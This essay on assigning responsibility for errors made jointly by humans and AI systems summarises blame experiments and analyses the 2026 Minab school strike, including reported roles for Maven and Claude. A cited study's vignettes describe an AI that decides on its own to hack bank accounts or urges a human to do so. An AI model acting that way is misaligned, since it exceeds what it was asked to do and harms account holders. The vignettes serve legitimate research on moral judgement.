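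The doctrine fits most joint errors poorly because it requires a crime by a subordinate. If the analyst honestly mistook the warehouse for a depot, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. The software cannot easily take the subordinate's place either, as Alessandra Spadaro indicates in the title of an article Bo cites, *A Weapon is No Subordinate*. Bo notes that many people still regard the commander as ultimately responsible and expect this to close the gap.

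A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. International law treats the conduct of a country's armed forces as the conduct of the state. Someone bringing a claim over the warehouse would have to show that the attack broke one of the state's obligations, such as the duty to take feasible precautions, but would not have to show which official suspected what. The state would then owe reparation, such as compensation or an apology, and nobody would go to prison. State responsibility therefore suits errors to which many people contributed. In practice, though, victims need either a court with jurisdiction over the state or a government willing to admit the breach.

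### Experiments on blame

Review boards are made up of people, and experiments suggest that people's first reactions to joint errors are unreliable. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants read stories in which a person and an AI both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated how much each was to blame from 0 to 100.

| Story | Human's blame | AI's blame |
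|---|---|---|
| Human tells the AI to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides on both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells the human to hack the accounts | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, and the human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

Participants mostly blamed whoever chose the harmful method, but they judged people more harshly than machines in the same role. For hacking on someone else's orders, a human received 87 points and an AI received 47. People are therefore likely to judge an analyst who follows a machine's recommendation more harshly than software that follows an analyst's instruction.

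Blame also depended on how the story described the AI. In one version of the second story, a language model planned the hacking and a separate tool carried it out. The human's actions were the same, but their average blame fell from 50 to 28. Describing the software at the airfield as "a detector, a ranking module and a display" could similarly make Analyst B look less blameworthy than calling it "the AI" would. These were online studies of fictional crimes, so the direction of the effects is more informative than their size.

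Experiments on cars come closer to the analyst's position, because the human and the machine share a task and one has to correct the other. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine et al., 2020) described crashes in which a car with a main driver and a monitoring driver killed a pedestrian. When only one driver erred, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine, but when both erred, they blamed the human more than the machine.

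*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version, gives the first experiment's average ratings, which combine blame and causal responsibility. When the machine drove and the human failed to correct it, the human scored 73 and the machine 57. When they swapped roles, the human scored 78 and the machine 53. Two machines that made the same pair of mistakes scored about 68 each, so the machine received lower ratings when its partner was human. In the second experiment, even a passenger who had no part in driving a fully automated car scored 33.

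The difference between human and machine was about 17 points in the first two experiments. It fell to 11 when the stories looked like newspaper articles, and to 2.6 when a representative sample of 2,000 Americans read such articles. The bias towards blaming the human therefore seems real but may be small among the general public. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* cites two studies that found the reverse, with people blaming the humans in automated vehicles less than the systems.

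A more worrying result for analysts concerns ability. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022), 250 people read about a car that drove itself for a long time and then suddenly asked the driver to take over. The driver failed to do so and the car crashed. In some versions the driver was looking for a podcast or reading the news, and in others the driver's mind had wandered.

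Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to prevent the crash, but still blamed them about 10 points more than attentive ones. Whether the distraction was deliberate made no clear difference. In the statistical model, the car's responsibility was about 65 points below the driver's and the manufacturer's about 56 points below. Each 10-point drop in the driver's perceived ability went with a change in blame of between a 2.3-point fall and a 0.7-point rise. This pattern of blame is an experimental example of the moral crumple zone. Beckers and colleagues consider it unreasonable, because long periods of supervising automation make anyone's attention drift.

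### When the AI was right

In the car experiments, both parties fail, but an analyst may also overrule software that turns out to be correct. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two imaginary malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain.

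| What jurors learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| It also missed the bleeding, and how often its negative results are wrong | 33% |
| It found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist's mistake was the same every time. Bernstein suggests that people tend to treat AI as if it never made errors, and reports that jurors were more sympathetic when told about error rates.

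This pattern gives professionals a reason to agree with the software. An analyst who rejects a correct box can expect harsher treatment than one who missed the same object unaided. If analysts respond by accepting doubtful boxes, they will miss fewer objects but raise more false alarms, which can kill people when the analysis is used for targeting.

Changing the order of work may reduce this pressure. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 participants, again used a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed. In one version, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, the radiologist reviewed the scan only after the AI had flagged it. Mock jurors were more lenient when the radiologist read the scan twice. Recording an analyst's first judgement before showing the boxes may therefore protect the analyst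 as well as help a reviewer measure reliance.

### Consequences for a review board

None of these experiments tested professional investigators, who may be less prone to such biases. A board can still take the simple precaution of deciding what the analyst was able to do, given the screen, time and instructions in the case, before discussing blame. Otherwise its members may, like the participants in the car experiment, acknowledge what the analyst was unable to do without letting it affect their conclusion.

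The board should also see the relevant error rates. In the earlier launcher example, the detector flagged 300 tiles, of which 90 held launchers. Because 70 percent of the flags were false, rejecting flags was a large part of the analyst's job. Without that context, "the AI found it and the analyst rejected it" would sound damning if the analyst had dismissed one of the 90 correct flags.

Figures for the detector's misses can also mislead. It missed 10 launchers among the 9,700 tiles it left unflagged. An advocate for the analyst could say that it missed one launcher in ten, and an opponent could say that only one unflagged tile in 970 held a launcher. Both figures are correct, but the first describes how well the detector finds launchers, while the second describes how much reason the analyst had to doubt an unflagged tile.

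Another check is to replace the software in the case with a human colleague. If Analyst B had raised the count from six to eight because an experienced colleague disagreed, some board members might call it a reasonable response to advice. They should then explain why the same response to a detector with a similar record was negligent. They may have a good reason, for example that B was warned about decoys in training.

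### Safety and disciplinary inquiries

After a serious error, an agency wants to prevent another and may need to discipline someone. Both aims are legitimate, but they call for different inquiries.

| | Safety inquiry | Disciplinary inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent similar errors | Decide whether someone broke a duty |
| Scope | The whole process, including cases that went well | The conduct of particular people |
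| Witnesses | Speak in confidence | May need a lawyer and the right to reply |
| Proof | A plausible cause can justify a cheap repair | The evidence must meet a formal standard |
| Result | Changes to data, software or procedure | Exoneration or a penalty |

The difference in the proof required matters for joint errors. In the earlier reliance example, there was a 37.5 percent chance that the software's advice had displaced a correct judgement. That chance could justify changing the display at once, but it would be far too low to support a finding that a particular analyst had given up a correct answer.

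Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for civil aviation accident investigations, makes prevention their sole objective and excludes apportioning blame or liability. After a serious crash, the US Air Force runs separate safety and accident investigations. Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, while the accident board gathers its own testimony for a public report. Said's inquiry into the Kabul strike was closer to a combined investigation, since it dealt with both procedures and possible crimes.

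Investigating cause and responsibility together damages the evidence because witnesses admit less when they could be punished. Suppose that 18 of the 20 analysts in an office approve boxes at a glance. In confidence, 15 of them might admit it. If an admission could end their careers, perhaps two would. The combined inquiry would then conclude that the analyst who made the error had departed from normal practice, when almost everyone worked that way. The finding would be biased against the individual, and the agency would leave the habit in place.

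The records become less complete as well, because analysts who expect their notes to appear in a disciplinary hearing will stop recording doubts such as Analyst B's "two unclear". They may also stop reporting harmless errors, which are often the only warning before a harmful one.

Mixing the inquiries can also ruin a legitimate disciplinary or criminal case. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), the US Supreme Court barred prosecutors from using statements that public employees made under threat of dismissal. If safety investigators compel an analyst to talk and give prosecutors the transcript, the prosecutors may have to prove that their other evidence did not come from it.

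Both inquiries can use the same images, logs and model versions, because these existed before anyone had to testify. The agency should secure copies first, then use separate interviews and investigators for each inquiry. A promise of confidentiality should cover what witnesses disclose in interviews, not the underlying facts, or an agency could hide a damaging log by handing it to the safety team. The promise needs exceptions for deliberate harm and falsified records, and witnesses have to know about them before they speak.

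## The Minab school strike as a worked case

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The building once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and US target data apparently still listed it as a military site. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility or released its investigation. A reviewer therefore has to work from satellite images, public statements and press reports, and record who supplied each fact.

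### Who reports what

Four American news organisations supply most of the inside information, often through outlets that republished or summarised their articles. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) described the preliminary findings of the military's inquiry. The Philadelphia Inquirer republished The Washington Post's account from the same day as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises an early Bloomberg report, and the Los Angeles Times republished Bloomberg's longer September account as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises CNN's July report that commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence. Later that month, Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard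 review of intelligence tied to strike* described CNN's findings on how the Pentagon had handled the inquiry.

Almost everyone who told these reporters about the cause did so anonymously, so when two outlets report the same fact, readers can't tell whether they share a source, and the agreement is weak confirmation. Officials who spoke under their own names disclosed much less. Admiral Brad Cooper, whose US Central Command (Centcom) carried out the attack, confirmed in March that his forces were using AI tools but said humans would always decide what to shoot.

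### The dead and the missiles

Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian harm in war, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. Its entry, updated on 8 October, also contains an older minimum of 152 dead and 117 children. In April, Ebrahim Taheri, the prosecutor of Minab County, announced a final toll of 156, including 120 students and a six-month-old fetus. He also withdrew Iran's earlier figure of 168. The two latest totals differ by one, and Airwars checked the prosecutor's names against other sources.

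Some sources still give higher figures. The New York Times reported that Iranian officials gave a toll of at least 175, and Cohen quotes state media as saying that 168 children and 14 adults died. Iran had earlier given 168 as the total number of dead, so someone may have mistaken that total for the number of children.

The Los Angeles Times reports that the strike used two Tomahawk cruise missiles. Airwars counts at least two, but quotes Ali Farhadi, a spokesman for Iran's education ministry, as saying three. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, also gives three, and asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first hit. If the navy launched all the missiles together, nobody had the chance to do so. A July reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still listed the number of munitions as unknown.

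Even the time of the strike is uncertain. The provincial governor put it at about 10:45, but an injured teacher, Fooziyeh Zakeri, told reporters the first missile hit at around 11:16.

### What the target data said

A review should begin by quoting the false statement, but nobody has published the database entry for the school building. The New York Times reports that target coding from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) labelled the building a military target. One of the Washington Post's sources said the building had been identified as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area, and did not know whether the US had hit the school by accident or had mistaken it for the depot.

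These versions imply different errors. A false label would send an accurate missile to the school, whereas a strike meant for a depot would suggest wrong coordinates or a stray weapon. The evidence favours a false label, so the error was probably a false alarm. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the US had directed the strikes at the school building itself and found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes, according to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

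In March, President Trump suggested that Iran had carried out the attack. The preliminary findings contradict that claim, and it needs its own inquiry, like the public statement after the Kabul strike.

### From military building to target

| Date | Event | Reported by | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 to about 2017 | A barrier separates the building from the base, and it gains its own entrances and a play area | The New York Times, The Philadelphia Inquirer, Los Angeles Times | Satellite images that others can check |
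| 2019 | An analyst notes the changes in a system with no link to the main target database | The Decoder, Los Angeles Times | Unnamed officials |
| By February 2026 | The military classification remains uncorrected | The New York Times, Los Angeles Times | Unnamed officials |
| Before the strike | Commanders bypass warnings that target intelligence is old | The New Arab, Cohen | Three unnamed sources |
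| Before the strike | The site enters Palantir's Maven Smart System and emerges as a recommended first-day target | Los Angeles Times | Unnamed officials |
| Before the strike | Staff complete in minutes much of the target-list work that used to take hours | Los Angeles Times | Unnamed officials |
| Before the strike | No civilian-harm specialist reviews the site | Los Angeles Times | Unnamed officials |

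The order of the last four events is uncertain, because no public account gives times for them.

The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder. Its replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Each target has an identification number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. One unnamed person told the Washington Post that for the school, this was probably either the DIA or Centcom's intelligence staff. Nobody has publicly established which.

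Maven combines more than 150 data inputs and helps commanders choose and rank targets. Accounts differ on the role of Claude, an Anthropic language model that works within Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. None of these accounts links Claude to the selection of the school.

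Maven may not have selected the site either. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. If it was already listed, Maven may only have affected its priority.

### Rival explanations

In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) answered critics who had blamed AI. The table compares its explanation with four others.

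| Explanation | Given by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Human analysts missed the change or failed to record it | Albergotti, March | Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign |
| Centcom used outdated DIA data without checking it | The New York Times, March | People briefed on the preliminary findings |
| Many failures accumulated, including over-reliance on AI | Los Angeles Times, September | Officials involved in the full inquiry |
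| There is no evidence that the software was at fault | Palantir, quoted by the Los Angeles Times | Company statement |
| The US knew of a substantial risk and acted recklessly | UN mission, quoted by The Business Times, September | The mission's published report |

The two March accounts mainly explain how the wrong classification arose and remained in the data. The September account adds reasons nobody caught the error before the strike. All three can be correct, so showing that people made the original mistake does not establish "humans, not AI".

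A comparable error occurred without modern AI in 1999, when a US air strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site. The precedent makes a purely human explanation of Minab plausible but does not rule out a contribution from Maven.

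There is also little public evidence of over-reliance on AI. Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and that the reason for this expectation was unclear. If a reviewer assumed the school's entry was current because Maven had not flagged it, that was an omission error. But no account identifies anyone who handled the Minab target and skipped a check for this reason.

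A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg, the Los Angeles Times' source, that the company was not responsible for data quality or for detecting faulty intelligence. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for data quality, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. The company's defence concerns duty rather than causation, since Maven could have met its contract in full and still helped cause the strike by ranking a false entry highly. Just Security raises the possibility that AI "laundered" the old classification by making it look like the result of fresh analysis.

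After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that such a check was feasible, but not that Palantir had been obliged to provide one.

The UN mission, which addressed the conduct of the state, found that the failure to update the databases and confirm the target "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on the report, and a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which receives the report. Before CNN reported the warnings, Just Security had argued that a mistake caused by old data would fall well short of the intent needed for a war crime, and that dereliction of duty under US military law was a more realistic charge. The warnings that many entries were old strengthen the case that commanders knew of a general risk, but not that they knew a particular building was a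 school.

### Correcting the entry

In one counterfactual test, the responsible agency reclassifies the building as a school before 2026. Military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have come off the list. This counterfactual test is the best supported because it requires only that planners follow ordinary practice.

A corrected entry would probably have prevented a strike aimed at the school, but there is some doubt about whether it would have prevented the deaths. The base next door would have remained a target, and US forces struck it that day, so the children could still have suffered some harm. The reviewer also needs to know whether the school had its own entry. If a single entry covered the whole compound, someone would have had to divide it.

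The test doesn't show that whoever maintained the entry was careless. Iran's navy had not historically been a top priority for the DIA, according to The New York Times, and a small staff may have been following instructions to work on other targets.

### Linking the 2019 note

The next test assumes that the analyst's note had appeared in the main target database. The claim that someone noticed the changes is reasonably well supported. Besides the account from the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, a CNN source said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes and that its findings never reached the database. However, both reports could come from the same person.

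Nobody has published the note's wording. The Decoder's headline says the note identified the site as a school, but the article says only that the analyst flagged changes there. A note that read "now a primary school" would probably have stopped the strike, but one that read "new wall and entrance" might not have, because a military base can also have a new wall.

A link would have helped only if someone read the note and acted on it. According to The Decoder, the building went through several reviews without anyone updating the database. Investigators could test whether analysts act on such notes by giving them disguised target files, some with notes, and recording how many they send back for checking.

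### Acting on a staleness warning

CNN's sources say the software warned about the age of the data. According to The New Arab, alerts within the Pentagon's target-development platform called for fresh verification, and commanders ignored them for "expediency". Reed (2026), in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, also summarising CNN, describes messages telling senior officials that the intelligence needed new vetting. A reviewer applying the test therefore has to ask what would have happened if commanders had acted on the warnings, rather than if the software had issued them.

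These reports are hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account of staff who expected Maven to flag stale data. The alerts may have been in the database but not carried over into Maven, or senior commanders may have seen them while their staff did not. No public account resolves the discrepancy. If Maven did display the alerts, the claim that people relied on the absence of a warning from Maven is much weaker.

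The number of alerts also matters, because if most of the Iranian targets carried one, the warning could not have distinguished the school from the rest. It would have been a reason to recheck the entire list. That recheck could have revealed the playground if it included opening a recent image, but not if it only confirmed that the old entry still existed.

### Adding a civilian-harm review

Civilian-harm specialists map the people and buildings around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Officials told Bloomberg that none of these specialists reviewed the school because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams by about 90 percent, leaving Centcom with one specialist instead of ten, and because planners had decided not to involve the teams. A May report by the Pentagon's inspector general supports part of this account. According to Reader Supported News'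 *Four Months After the Horrific Iran School Bombing, Fears Grow*, it found that the military no longer had the people, tools or infrastructure to comply with two laws on protecting civilians.

Reversing either decision alone might have changed nothing. A team of ten could not have helped if planners excluded it, and one specialist could hardly have examined more than 1,000 targets. A reviewer who applies the but-for test to each decision separately could therefore conclude that neither was a cause, so the reviewer should also test the effect of reversing both.

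A full review could have found plenty of public evidence of the school, which had a website and had been online for years, as the title of The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* indicates. But the Los Angeles Times says it is unclear whether such a review would have raised questions about the site. Evidence is missing on the teams' record in earlier operations, including how often they found misclassified buildings and whether commanders then removed those buildings from the target list.

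### Allowing more time

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that the demand for an overwhelming attack had shortened the final preparations. CNN's sources also said that warnings were bypassed because of haste. But the entry had been wrong for about nine years, and earlier reviews had not corrected it. Extra hours would have helped only if staff had used them to compare the entry with recent information.

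Checking the targets may have been manageable. If checking one target takes half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for 50 analysts. The Israeli military says the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying targets before the war. Checks spread over that preparation might therefore not have delayed the attack.

The report that hours of work shrank to minutes is about preparing target lists. It doesn't state how long anyone spent on the school, so the reviewer needs the time stamps. Albergotti describes a human review in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike as normal practice, while The Decoder says it is unclear whether Centcom requested the optional vetting that checks a target's underlying intelligence.

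Delay could also have saved lives without correcting the error in the target assessment. The school was closing because of the war, and many parents had received the first message half an hour or less before the missiles hit. A strike later that day might have destroyed an almost empty building.

### Whether AI would have avoided the error

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in much more information than human-led systems, and that a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. The information was available, but the claim about AI is an untested counterfactual, and Albergotti doesn't specify which system would have received which data.

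Maven was already in use, and Bloomberg reported that it recommended the site. A model given only the old entry would have had no good basis for flagging it as wrong. Access to better data would not have guaranteed a correct answer, as the *EarthRecord* agents showed when they failed to cross-check a faulty satellite sensor.

To test the claim, investigators could rerun the archived software on the files it had in February, then again with recent images and public web pages added. The test set should mix buildings that have changed use with real military sites, because a system that flagged every target would also flag the school. Investigators should disguise the locations, since newer models may have been trained on text about Minab. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that Palantir's new functions had caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for misses or false alarms.

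The opposite claim, that the school would have survived without AI, is equally untested. Without Maven, staff might have had to examine fewer targets more slowly, but they might also have copied the same false entry from an older list.

### The unpublished report

Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March, led by an officer from outside Centcom, according to Fox News. Cohen reports that Centcom received the findings in April. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Cooper told Congress in May that the inquiry was "coming to the end". In mid-October, Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. No news of its publication had appeared by early December 2026.

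Congress has tried to force the release of the Pentagon's investigation. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but that deadline has no effect while the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing. A Senate committee's version would restrict Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the investigation, according to Amnesty International USA. In November, *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik citing Iranian state media, reported that Iran had begun proceedings in the US and four European countries.

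The Pentagon had also not ordered a standard intelligence review by early July. After a major strike, DIA analysts normally examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was supposed to replace this review, to keep agencies with a role in the strike from investigating it. The concern is reasonable, since the DIA supplied the disputed data. But its analysts could have assembled the evidence without deciding who was at fault, and one source said both inquiries could have run at once.

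Centcom has restricted the interviews to a handful of officers, so lessons that could prevent another such error may not have reached the commanders who were still ordering strikes.

### Records that would settle the open points

| Record | Open point |
|---|---|
| The target entry and its edit history | What the false statement was, whether the school had its own entry, and who had to update it |
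| The 2019 note and its access log | Whether the note identified a school, and who opened it |
| The staleness alerts, with recipients and responses | Whether they concerned this target, and who dismissed them |
| Maven's stored inputs, rankings and screens | Whether it had the entry's date, displayed a warning or raised the target's priority |
| The Maven contract, training material and user guidance | Why staff expected it to find stale data |
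| Vetting, legal and approval logs with times | Which checks took place and what each reviewer saw |
| Recent images in the target file | Whether reviewers could have recognised the school |
| Launch and damage-assessment records | How many missiles hit, and whether anyone could have stopped the later ones |
| Interviews from March and April | What staff believed about the building and the software |
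| Files for a random sample of other Iranian targets | Whether the same weaknesses affected the whole list |

Some of these records may reveal intelligence sources or military procedures, so the Pentagon could give cleared reviewers the originals and publish a redacted account. It has less reason to withhold the building's history, since commercial satellite images already show the walls, entrances and playground.
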